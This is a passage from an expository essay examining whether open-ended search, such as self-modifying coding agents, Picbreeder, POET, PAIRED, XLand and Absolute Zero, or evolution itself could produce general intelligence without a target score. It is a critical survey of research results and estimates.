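*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied similar ideas to coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software. The language model stayed the same, but each agent could rewrite the code around it, such as its editing tools and its procedure for checking its work.

The system started with one agent. In each round it chose a parent from an archive, and a language model read the record of the parent's failures and proposed an improvement. The parent then made that change to its own code. If the resulting child could still edit software, the system tested it on programming tasks and added it to the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

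The chance of becoming a parent rose with an agent's test score and fell with the number of working children it already had. For example, an agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be chosen. The search still has a target, because scores matter throughout, but a low score never rules an agent out.

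The starting agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which uses real software problems, and 14% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The results after 80 rounds were as follows:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

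The large gap between the full system and the version without an archive overstates the case against following a score. Without an archive, the system continued from its latest agent even when the latest change had made it worse, which few designers would allow. The version that always modifies the best agent is closer to ordinary selection, and it closed most of the gap. On Polyglot, it solved 15 of 50 tasks (30.0%) and the full system solved 19 (38.0%), a difference that could be due to chance. Repeating the runs to find out would take a long time, since one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

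The history of the best SWE-bench agent gives some more direct evidence. At rounds 4 and 56, one of its ancestors scored below its own parent but had descendants that beat every earlier agent. A search that always modified the best agent so far would have abandoned that line, although it might have found another equally good one.

Zhang and colleagues also relied on knowledge about their target. Programming tasks come with tests that show whether a solution works. They assumed that getting better at programming also makes an agent better at improving itself, which is plausible because self-improvement is a programming task. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the system, points out that people designed the original system's procedure for proposing improvements specifically for coding, which limits that system in other fields.

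A later variant, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, is meant to measure stepping stones more directly. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by the productivity of an agent's *clade*, meaning the agent and its descendants. A mediocre agent with excellent descendants would then count as valuable. This measure is closer to what a designer wants to know, but the system has to produce and score some descendants first.

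### Pictures that nobody set out to make

The best-known evidence for Stanley and Lehman's thesis comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing a colour from the coordinates of each point. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more as parents, and the program produced variations on them. Users could also breed from pictures that others had published.

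Most such networks draw meaningless blobs, but users found thousands of interesting pictures, including faces, cars and butterflies. Picbreeder kept every picture's ancestry, so researchers could check how users had arrived at it. Lehman and Stanley report that in most cases even quite recent ancestors did not look like the final object. Users had chosen the ancestors of a car for some other quality they liked. Those who set out to breed a particular kind of picture often failed and got frustrated.

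This is good evidence that stepping stones don't have to resemble what they lead to. But Picbreeder relied on people to judge what was interesting at every step, and had no formula for it. They could notice a promising picture without knowing what it would become, an ability that comes from general intelligence. A designer who wanted to run the same process without people would need a substitute for their judgement.

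Woolley and Stanley ran a more controlled test in 2011. They set finished Picbreeder pictures as targets for the same evolutionary algorithm, using the same kind of network. The pictures were reachable, since users had already evolved them. But Lehman and Stanley report that the algorithm could not effectively evolve them again when it selected for resemblance to the target.

However, a picture that one search can't reach as a target may be reachable for another. In a later paper, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) set a Picbreeder picture of a skull as the target for gradient descent, which produced an apparently identical skull. It failed on the irregular network wiring that had evolved in Picbreeder and succeeded only after the researchers converted the network into regular layers. They also gave it the right colour for every point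 of the picture, which is feedback that a designer with no finished example to copy cannot give.

### The same picture from different networks

Kumar and colleagues were more interested in how the two networks drew the skull. Each neuron responds to every point of the picture, so its entire behaviour can be displayed as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and separate neurons handled features such as the eyes and mouth. The network trained by gradient descent built the skull from disorderly patterns that became symmetrical only in the last layer.

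The researchers also saw the difference when they varied one connection at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single connection could open or close the mouth while the rest remained a recognisable skull. In the other network, every such change produced meaningless distortion. Kumar and colleagues call the other network's disorderly structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

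If they are right about why this matters, reaching the target is not enough either. Both networks would get a perfect score for drawing the skull, so selection on that score could not tell them apart. Yet one looks like a much better starting point for drawing a different face. That difference is very important to a designer who wants general intelligence, because general intelligence includes the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks.

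It is less certain that having a target caused the disorder. The Picbreeder network grew from a simpler one over many generations of human choices, while the other started at full size with random connections. Either difference might explain the result. Kumar and colleagues call Picbreeder a toy domain and do not claim that its way of searching is better. Their evidence from language models is also thin. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They admit that such signs can fade as models get larger, but suspect the disorder may remain underneath.

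*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a follow-up, tests one of the predicted consequences, again with pairs of small networks that draw identical pictures. Neural networks often suffer from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning something new destroys what they had learned before. The paper reports in its title that the orderly networks forget less. That would be a practical advantage that the original score could not have detected, but no one has yet shown it in a large model.

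## Programs that generate their own training environments

Novelty search varies the candidates but not the environment, so a search that runs in a maze can only produce better ways of moving around a maze. Clune wants a program that also keeps inventing new environments, together with agents that can cope with them. Each environment has an ordinary score, such as how far a robot walks, and Clune expects general intelligence to emerge eventually as the solution to one or more of these environments. If that is right, Premise 1 is false, because selection could produce general intelligence without a score aimed at it.

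### Target tasks and open-ended search

Clune distinguishes two ways of generating environments. In the *target-task approach*, the designer picks a task and searches for environments that prepare a learner for it. To get a robot that opens doors, for example, a program could generate many practice rooms, train a robot in each, and keep the rooms whose robots later open real doors most often.

Programs can generate their own training environments for small targets. Clune describes an experiment in which one neural network learned to generate training images for a second network, which then had to recognise handwritten digits. The images didn't look like digits to people, but the second network learned from them four times faster than from real examples. Clune thinks the approach is unrealistic for general intelligence because it needs a definition and a measure that nobody has, and any such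 measure would probably be sparse and deceptive.

In the *open-ended approach*, the program generates an ever-growing collection of environments and solutions without working towards a final task. Clune says this avoids having to define or measure general intelligence, since "we will know it when we see it". As with novelty search, people only have to recognise success.

A designer who can recognize general intelligence knows when to stop the program, but that ability gives no reason to think the program will ever produce it. If the program runs for ten years and produces better and better walking robots, the designer learns only that it hasn't worked yet. Clune points out that a program could go on inventing forever without producing general intelligence, for instance by inventing only music. He also considers whether an intelligence from an invented world might be too alien for people to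 communicate with, and answers that a truly general intelligence could presumably learn to communicate with us. That seems fair, although people would have to suspect that it was intelligent before they made much effort to talk to it.

### POET

The best-known early program of this kind is the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested on a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross an obstacle course without falling over. A short list of numbers describes each course: the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground.

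POET starts with flat ground and a robot whose neural network has random parameters. It then repeats three operations.

1. It copies courses on which a robot already does well and changes some of the numbers slightly. It discards a new course if the robot scores below 50 on it (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones.
2. It trains each course's robot on that course, using an evolutionary method much like the one that Qiu and colleagues later applied to language models.
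3. It tries out robots on each other's courses. If a visiting robot does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

In the main runs, POET kept 20 courses active at once and dropped the oldest to make room for new ones. A robot solved a course if it reached the far end with a score of at least 230.

Wang and colleagues then trained new robots directly on courses that POET had solved, starting from random parameters and making five attempts at each course.

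| Course | Best score in five direct attempts (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps together | 19.2 |

Robots lost 100 points for falling, so the directly trained ones learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still. The score is again deceptive, because standing still is a robot's best option until it is fairly good at jumping.

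A more demanding comparison used a series of courses that began with flat ground and moved step by step towards the target. This method got as much computation as POET had used on the same course. It often solved the easiest group of targets but fell well short on the two harder groups.

These results somewhat overstate POET's advantage, because POET had already solved every course in the comparison. A program that tries many courses is bound to solve some of them, whereas the competing methods had to solve those particular ones. Nobody tested whether POET could reach a difficult course chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues say that it cannot guarantee reaching such a target. This limitation applies to general intelligence, which is a target chosen in advance even if nobody writes it into the score.

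The evidence about swapping robots between courses is better, because it compares POET with a version that had swapping turned off, which never solved a course in the hardest group. Swapping helped one robot that had learned to shuffle across flat ground on its knees, which worked well enough that further training hardly changed it. A copy of it was moved to a course with small stumps, where kneeling made it trip, and it gradually learned to stand up and jump. Back on the flat course, the copy replaced the kneeling robot and eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling robot after the same amount of training. A designer who wanted a better walk on flat ground would probably not have thought of adding stumps.

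However, POET was a small system. Its robots could walk and jump over obstacles, and each of the main runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, described the original as still struggling to balance creativity and optimisation.

### Regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 were picked by hand for this robot and this way of scoring. A designer would have to pick new ones for a different kind of environment. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) criticised POET for its hand-chosen threshold and proposed PAIRED, a method that finds the right difficulty by comparing two agents.

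The designer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as a square floor on which walls can go anywhere. PAIRED trains three neural networks together. One is the learner, the agent that the designer actually wants. A second agent attempts the same mazes. The third network is a generator, which decides where to put the walls, the exit and the starting point. The generator's score is the *regret*:

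regret = return of the second agent − return of the learner

The return is the total reward an agent collects, and here it is higher if the agent reaches the exit sooner. The second agent is also trained to raise the regret, while the learner is trained to lower it. Suppose the generator could build any of these four mazes.

| Invented maze | Second agent | Learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
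| One wall to walk round | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long, winding route | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exit walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generator does best with the single wall, which is the easiest maze that the learner fails and the second agent solves. Once the learner can walk round a wall as quickly as the second agent, the regret on that maze falls to zero, and the generator does best with the winding route instead. The mazes therefore get harder as the learner improves, without anyone setting a threshold.

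An older method rewarded the generator for making the learner fail. In the table, that generator would earn the same reward for the walled-in exit as for the winding route, although the learner can learn nothing from a maze with no solution. Regret rules out impossible mazes because the second agent fails them too.

Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on human-designed mazes that were not used in training. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's learners reached the exit in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for the older method and none for learners trained on randomly placed walls. On another, called Maze, PAIRED's learners succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other two groups never did. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, but the differences are large, even though PAIRED's learners still failed most of the time.

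True regret can't be measured directly because it compares the learner with the best possible agent, which nobody has. PAIRED uses a second learner instead. If a maze has a solution that neither agent can find, its estimated regret is zero, just like that of a maze with no solution, and the generator gains nothing by building it. The training therefore depends on the second agent getting ahead of the learner. Dennis and colleagues prove that the learner's worst-case regret is as small as possible if training settles into a state where the learner cannot improve its result and the generator and second agent cannot improve theirs, even by changing together. If no network can improve by changing alone, but the generator and second agent might still gain by changing together, Dennis and colleagues show only that the learner does at least as well as the second agent in every maze. They also note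 that agents learning together do not always settle.

### XLand and AdA

DeepMind generated training environments on a much larger scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). Agents played games in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with ramps, cubes, spheres and up to three players. A program generated both the landscape and the rules. Each player's goal combined simple relations, for example "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see an opponent". With about 200 such relations, XLand allowed more than 10^37 different two-player games, not counting variations in the landscape.

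Most randomly generated tasks would have been far too easy or too hard, so the program filtered them. It tested each proposed task by running the agent and a player that acted at random ten times each. It kept the task only if the agent seldom scored very well, the agent usually beat the random player, and the random player did badly. Without this filter, the agent's results on its weaker games fell by about 65%.

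DeepMind then tested the final agent on games and landscapes held out of training. The agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve. It could earn some reward by meeting the goal for only a moment, so this is evidence of breadth more than of skill. In a separate test, the agent had to reach an object on a higher floor with no ramp, a situation that could never occur in training. It threw things around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues admit that the throwing may have been a general habit of moving things around when nothing else worked.

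XLand is a less clear case against Premise 1 than POET. Stooke and colleagues say that general capability is "not strictly defined", but they wanted agents that fail completely on few tasks, do well on many, and are broad rather than narrow. To measure this, they ranked each agent's results from its worst game up to its middle one, and counted one agent as better than another only if it was at least as good at every point in the ranking and better at one or more. In the later stages of training, they used a simpler version of this measure to choose which agents' settings to copy. They had therefore aimed part of the selection at breadth without a theory of intelligence. This may be more encouraging for a designer than a program that has no aim, but it counts against Premise 2 or Premise 3 rather than Premise 1.

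*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, extended this work. The new version of XLand had over 10^40 possible tasks, many with hidden rules that the agent, AdA, had to discover for itself. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. AdA got several tries at each task and could remember the earlier ones. Its parameters did not change during the test, so any improvement came from what it remembered.

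On new tasks from the same generator, extra tries improved AdA's score in over 80% of cases. The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both AdA and human players. Both improved with practice, AdA at least as steeply as the people, although the people complained of lag. Choosing training tasks by an estimate of regret worked better than using a filter like the one from 2021, and both worked much better than choosing at random.

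AdA learned unfamiliar rules in a few minutes, which is closer to general intelligence in the working sense than anything POET or PAIRED produced. But people could solve a few of the hand-written tasks that AdA could not. One required pushing one object with another, which *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes as extremely rare in XLand, so the coverage problem had returned even in a space of 10^40 tasks.

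### What the generator can express

The number of tasks in a space is a poor measure of how much the tasks cover. A program that generates addition problems from two whole numbers, each below 10^20, can also produce 10^40 different problems, but they all exercise the same skill. XLand's tasks are far more varied, but none involves reading a letter or comforting a friend.

A generator's *environment encoding*, the format in which it describes environments, limits what it can produce. POET's encoding was a list of numbers for gaps, stumps and steps, so it could not have produced a course with a door, however much computation it used. Clune lists other things it could never produce, including tire swings, swimming, chess and mathematics. When people write the encoding, they decide which kinds of problem can come up, and if they don't know what general intelligence requires, they may leave out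 something essential.

Clune's answer is an encoding that can describe any possible learning environment. He calls this *Darwin Complete*, by analogy with Turing-complete computers, which can carry out any computation. His candidate is a recurrent neural network that generates the whole environment, since such networks can in principle compute anything. The designer wouldn't have to know which environments matter, because the encoding could describe all of them.

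But nearly all of these environments would be useless. Clune concedes that a fully expressive encoding may make the space too large to search. He suggests that designers might restrict it to worlds with physics like ours, which would also make the resulting skills more relevant to us. This is sensible, but it means the designer is again choosing which environments to include. As with Legg and Veness's advice on reference machines, though, the choice depends more on knowledge of the world than on knowledge of minds.

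Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefentstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, make a related criticism of training in simulators. They argue that a simulator with adjustable settings can contain an enormous number of tasks but only offers experience of the domain it was built to simulate. Their example is a virtual assistant that shops and books taxis for people. If it trained on one fixed simulation, it would go out of date as products and events changed. They want a second search, outside the simulator, that keeps looking for new data and environments to learn from. Somebody or something would then have to decide which new data are worth having.

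### Deciding what is interesting

Difficulty filters cannot make that decision. Suppose an agent has learned to stack four blocks. Stacking five is a little harder, so it passes the filter, and so do six and seven. Stacking four blocks next to a red wall may pass as well. A program could generate tasks like these for years, all at the right level of difficulty, without the agent learning much.

Clune considered how to score the environment generator a wide-open question. He found it most promising to reward an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than beginners do and still have something to learn in it. The first condition should exclude worlds that are strange in arbitrary ways, because earlier experience would not help in them. But stacking seven blocks meets both conditions. He also left open how to keep the environments relevant to people.

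In 2023 Clune, Lehman, Stanley and Jenny Zhang proposed using a language model to help choose an agent's training tasks. Their system, OMNI, prompts the model with a list of tasks the agent can already do and has it pick which of the remaining tasks would be interesting to learn next. OMNI combines these picks with a measure of how fast the agent is improving. In one experiment, the researchers used a simple survival game and mixed useful tasks with many dull or impossible ones. Agents trained on OMNI's choices did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by the measure of improvement alone.

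OMNI could only choose from tasks that the environment already offered. Its 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, has a language model write the environment and its scoring as code. A model also checks whether the new task is interestingly different from earlier ones. Code can describe any environment that a computer can simulate, so in principle this comes close to Clune's Darwin Complete ideal. But the language model narrows the search, because it mostly proposes tasks that resemble what people have written about, such as crossing a bridge or kicking a ball into a goal.

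Picbreeder would have needed roughly this substitute for human judgement to run without its users. The designer doesn't need a theory of what makes a task interesting, because the language model has learned this from human writing. But the method still relies on the judgement of people, who are already generally intelligent. That is not a problem if the aim is only to build general intelligence, but success would not show that general intelligence can arise from a search that people haven't guided. The model's judgements are also a proxy, and a generator that optimises hard against them might find tasks that the model rates as interesting but that teach the agent nothing.

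### Open-ended for whom

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. They call a system open-ended if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer.

They define both words by how well the observer can predict the system's products. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the T-th product after seeing the first t. The products are *novel* if, for a fixed t, every product after the t-th is followed by another with a larger expected error. They are *learnable* if, for a fixed T, the expected error falls as the observer sees more of the earlier products.

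For example, suppose a student watches a chess program improve by playing against itself. After watching ten games, the student predicts moves in game 20 with an error of 2 and moves in game 100 with an error of 4, because the program's play will have changed more by game 100. After fifty games, the student's error for game 100 is down to 3. If this pattern continues, the program is open-ended for that student. A screen of random dots is not open-ended, because watching it longer never improves the student's predictions. A clock isn't either, because its later positions are no harder to predict than its earlier ones.

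The definition correctly excludes the block-stacking program, because a person soon sees the pattern and can predict the hundredth task as easily as the tenth, so the tasks stop being novel. But whether a program meets the definition depends on the observer. Someone who knows no chess might find a grandmaster's games as unpredictable as random dots, and a much stronger player might find the improving program's games boring. Somebody has to choose the observer, and choosing "people like us" reintroduces human judgement in another form. The definition also doesn't require general intelligence, so a system could satisfy it by producing an endless series of surprising but learnable songs.

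### More general than before

Jiang and colleagues try to avoid a fixed target by comparing systems with one another. In their definition, a model passes a task if it reaches a minimum standard, and model A is more general than model B on a set of tasks if A passes more of them and does at least as well as B on every task B passes. Suppose B passes five tasks out of ten. If A passes the same five and two more, and scores at least as well as B on those five, A is more general. If A passes seven but fails one of B's five, neither is more general.

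Jiang and colleagues call a system that keeps becoming more general in this sense an *increasingly general intelligence*, and they treat producing one as equivalent to producing general intelligence. This helps designers because they no longer have to say what a finished general intelligence would be like. They only need to check that each version of the system is more general than the last.

Jiang and colleagues add that such a system would in time overtake any system that is not increasingly general. This doesn't follow from the definition alone. Suppose a system learns to stack one more block every day and never learns anything else. It passes more tasks each day and loses none, so it keeps becoming more general. But it will never be more general than a program that can hold a conversation, because it will never pass the conversation tasks. To overtake everything else, a system has to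 explore widely enough to reach each kind of task eventually. Jiang and colleagues want exploration to do this, but they have no guarantee that it will.

The definition also needs a set of tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest the tasks that people do, would do or would benefit from, which seems a good choice if the aim is to produce something useful. Nobody can list all of these tasks, so any comparison would have to use a sample, and the coverage problem would return. Their proposal does remove the need to weigh one ability against another, as long as the new system is at least as good as the old one at every task.

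### A language model that sets its own problems

By 2025 researchers were applying the same ideas to language models. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to invent programming problems and solve them, without any problems written by people. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. The model might have to predict what a program will print, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples.

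A computer acts as the checker by running the code. The score for inventing a problem depends on how often the model solves it:

- if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the inventor gets 0
- otherwise it gets 1 minus the success rate.

A problem that the model solves in one attempt out of four therefore earns 0.75, and one that it solves in three out of four earns 0.25. As in POET and PAIRED, the score favours problems just beyond what the solver can do reliably, but here the same model proposes and solves the problems. A solvable problem that the model never solves earns nothing, so this score has the same weakness as regret.

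The model also improved at tasks the generator did not produce, which is the most important result for general intelligence. All of the training problems were about code, but a seven-billion-parameter model already specialised for programming gained about 15 percentage points on a set of mathematics tests. The test questions came from mathematics competitions for people, whereas AdA's held-out tasks were made from the same parts as its training tasks.

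The "zero" in the title refers only to the later training. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, including mathematics, so the result is less dramatic than the title suggests. A network with random parameters could not have written a working program, so it could not have set itself a first problem. The later training may have taught the model new ways to reason, or it may have made it better at using what it already knew, and a higher test score isn't enough to tell which.

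The encoding is also much wider than POET's, because a programming language can express any computation, although the model only writes programs that its earlier training makes likely. The checker can verify that a program prints 17, but not that the program was worth writing, and it cannot assess an explanation, a business plan or an apology. If this kind of training produces skill at such tasks, that skill will have to transfer from problems that a computer can check.

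## Evolution, and how common suitable environments are

Programs that invent their own environments have so far produced agents far less general than people. Evolution produced people without anyone directing it, but that is a single known success. Because Premise 1 is about reliability, whether evolution is a counterexample depends on how often a process like it succeeds.

### The argument from evolution

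*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes a short version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Shulman and Bostrom find two arguments here. They call one the *argument from problem difficulty*:

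- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that it doesn't take extraordinary luck.
- If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* starts with the same two claims. Its third claim is that engineers will soon have computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that led to humans. They could then get human-level intelligence by running evolution again.

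Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms threatens Premise 1. The argument from problem difficulty is compatible with Premise 1, because engineers may succeed by working out what intelligence is and then aiming at it. The argument from problem difficulty also requires some optimism about engineers that the history of evolution can't justify. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone with enough of that optimism doesn't need evolution in the argument, because sufficiently clever engineers could solve problems that were too hard for evolution.

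Both arguments depend on the claim that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

### Every evolved observer sees a success

Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, any intelligent beings who study their own planet's history will find that intelligence evolved there. Shulman and Bostrom call this an *observation selection effect*. Similarly, someone who interviews only lottery winners will find that every ticket won, however bad the odds were.

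People disagree about how to reason from evidence that has been filtered like this. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules using a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, ten people come into existence, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people do, in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of them finds she is in room 7 and wonders how the coin landed.

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random member of the group of observers that actually exists. Before she sees her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Everyone has a room number of 10 or lower after heads, but only one person in a hundred does after tails, so seeing her number raises the probability of heads to 100/101.

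The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) adds that her existence is evidence that many observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before she sees her room number she should think tails a hundred times as likely. Seeing the number then cancels this out, leaving her at even odds.

Under SSA, the fact that humans evolved favours neither hypothesis, because all evolved observers would see the same thing. Under SIA, it favours the non-hard hypothesis by a factor of about 10^1000, because that hypothesis implies so many more observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who follows SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the non-hard hypothesis, even if all the other evidence made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times as likely.

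SIA rules out the possibility that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, almost regardless of what biologists discover. It doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because if intelligence usually arose quickly, fewer observers would find themselves on a planet where it took 4.5 billion years. SIA also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided that this had any prior chance of being true. I doubt many designers would base a research programme on a principle with that consequence, so it also matters what the evidence shows under SSA.

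### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under SSA, anything our ancestors needed to become intelligent had to appear in our past, so we can learn little from its appearance about how hard it was to evolve. *Convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability, is useful evidence because the ability did not have to appear again in animals that are not our ancestors.

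The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have memory, communicate visually and use tools. Crows and ravens split from our line about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split off about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number. So evolution seems to have gone from worms to fairly sophisticated minds several times.

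In a set of slides, Shulman gives three possible interpretations of this. Human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve from a simple nervous system. There may be a hard step between the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee and that of a human. Or the wormlike ancestor may, by extraordinary luck, have had a type of brain that was easy to extend. Nervous systems have a single ancient origin, which all these animals share.

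The absence of a second human-level species on Earth is not strong evidence for a hard step between crow-level and human-level intelligence. Humans have driven many animals extinct, including every other hominid, and may have prevented any competitor from evolving. However, Shulman and Bostrom also warn that a crow's intelligence could be like a chess program's, impressive but impossible to build up into anything more general.

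The timing of evolution gives some further evidence. Suppose burglars each have an hour to open several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Even a lock that would normally take a million years will have taken them well under an hour, so we can't tell it from one that would normally take ten hours. But we can learn something about how many hard locks there were, because if there were a great many, most successful burglars would finish just before the hour was up.

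For a planet, a *hard step* is one whose expected time is longer than the whole period in which the planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Of all the similar planets where intelligence evolves at some point, the share where it evolves as early as it did here is therefore about

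(4.5/5.6)ⁿ

This probability is 22% for seven steps, about 1% for twenty, and less than one in a billion for a hundred. So there were probably few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there was at most one in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

This doesn't show that evolution was easy, because a single hard step can be arbitrarily hard, but it helps show where the difficulty might be. If the luck came before nervous systems, for example in the origin of life, designers may not need to repeat it, since they can start with artificial neurons. However, real neurons might have some important property that artificial ones lack. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SSA gives a mixed picture, with "perhaps moderate support" for the claim that evolution was non-hard, which seems about right.

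### The cost of running evolution again

If evolution was non-hard, a designer could in principle repeat it. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computation this would take by counting the neurons a computer would have to simulate, most of which belong to insects.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Insects alive at one time | 10^19 |
| Neurons in a fruit fly | 10^5 |
| Neurons in all insects | 10^24 |
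| Neurons in all animals, with a generous allowance for the rest | 10^25 |
| Period of evolution to simulate | 1 billion years |
| Time allowed for the simulation | 1 year |

Before farming, all the humans alive had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them, so they make no difference to the total.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail matters. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second, and the most detailed models take about 10^10. Models that treat groups of neurons together could reduce this to about one per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second.

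The top of that range follows from their figures, since 10^25 neurons × 10^10 operations × a billionfold speed-up is 10^44. With one operation per neuron per second, the same calculation gives 10^34 for the bottom, so the published figure is a thousand times too low unless they assumed some further reduction.

A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so their range is 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations in total. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26. Repeating evolution would therefore take about a trillion times as much computation as Grok 4 at the low end, and about 10^25 times at the high end. Companies seldom publish these numbers, and the largest runs since then have probably used more, but a factor of ten either way would hardly change the comparison.

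When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that rate would have brought the supercomputer only to the bottom of the range.

They think a designer could do much better than evolution did, but the saving "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", and these possibilities lead to completely different conclusions.

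| Computation saved | Operations left, low estimate | Operations left, high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10^5 | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^46 |
| Factor of 10^10 | 3 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Factor of 10^25 | 3 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^26 |

A company that could train Grok 4 could also run 3 × 10^26 operations, and a laptop could run 3 × 10^13 in a few minutes. But 3 × 10^33 is six million times the number of operations used to train Grok 4. So the estimate shows that copying evolution neuron for neuron is out of reach, but not whether an improved version is too.

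### Where the savings come from

Since the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on these savings, it matters whether a designer could make them without understanding general intelligence.

Some of them don't require that understanding. Computers run on electricity, so there is no need to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, but a program could record them and stop producing them. It could also detect that different mutations have similar effects, which evolution can't do.

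Selecting specifically for intelligence can also make the search more efficient than natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom observe that much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, and that it often works against intelligence because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. They suggest using a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests, an idea they take from Legg. They also suggest an artificial environment designed to promote the kind of intelligence the designer wants, such as abstract reasoning and general problem-solving.

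Selecting for abstract reasoning makes the argument circular again. The designer is then scoring part of general intelligence directly, and has to know that abstract reasoning is the right part and how to grade it. The argument was supposed to show that selection works without a score aimed at general intelligence, so it can't rely on savings that come from using one.

Even deciding what to leave out of a simulation can require some understanding. For instance, a designer who dropped the seemingly unnecessary contest between parasites and immune systems might remove something important without knowing it. Some biologists think that parasites are a large part of why animals reproduce sexually, and choosing mates may have helped to make humans intelligent.

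A designer can use more computation to make up for less understanding, but we don't know how much more is needed. The circularity problem may not matter much in practice if the savings that need no theory of intelligence reduce the required computation by 20 orders of magnitude, but it matters a great deal if they reduce it by only five.

### Easy paths and hard paths

Designers don't have to copy Earth, so they may care less about how lucky evolution was here than about how many environments of any kind would work. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has named the two main answers. The *easy-paths hypothesis* is that training leads readily to general intelligence in many environments. The *hard-paths hypothesis* is that such environments are rare, even among complex ones that contain many separate tasks. The earlier example of picking environments at random, with a success rate of either one in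 a hundred or one in a million, is a crude version of this disagreement.

Ngo's distinction concerns whether small improvements lead to general intelligence, as well as whether general intelligence is the best solution. In a given environment, a generally intelligent agent might score far higher than any other, yet small improvements might never produce one. So the hard-paths hypothesis could be true even if general intelligence were the best possible solution in almost every environment.

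He takes it seriously partly because chess, Go and StarCraft all turned out to need less general intelligence than people had expected. Another reason is a thought experiment in which an animal species is given as many neurons as a human has, but its brain stays the same size and weight and uses no energy. Only the brain evolves, and the body does not change. After a hundred million years or so, would the species be able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws?

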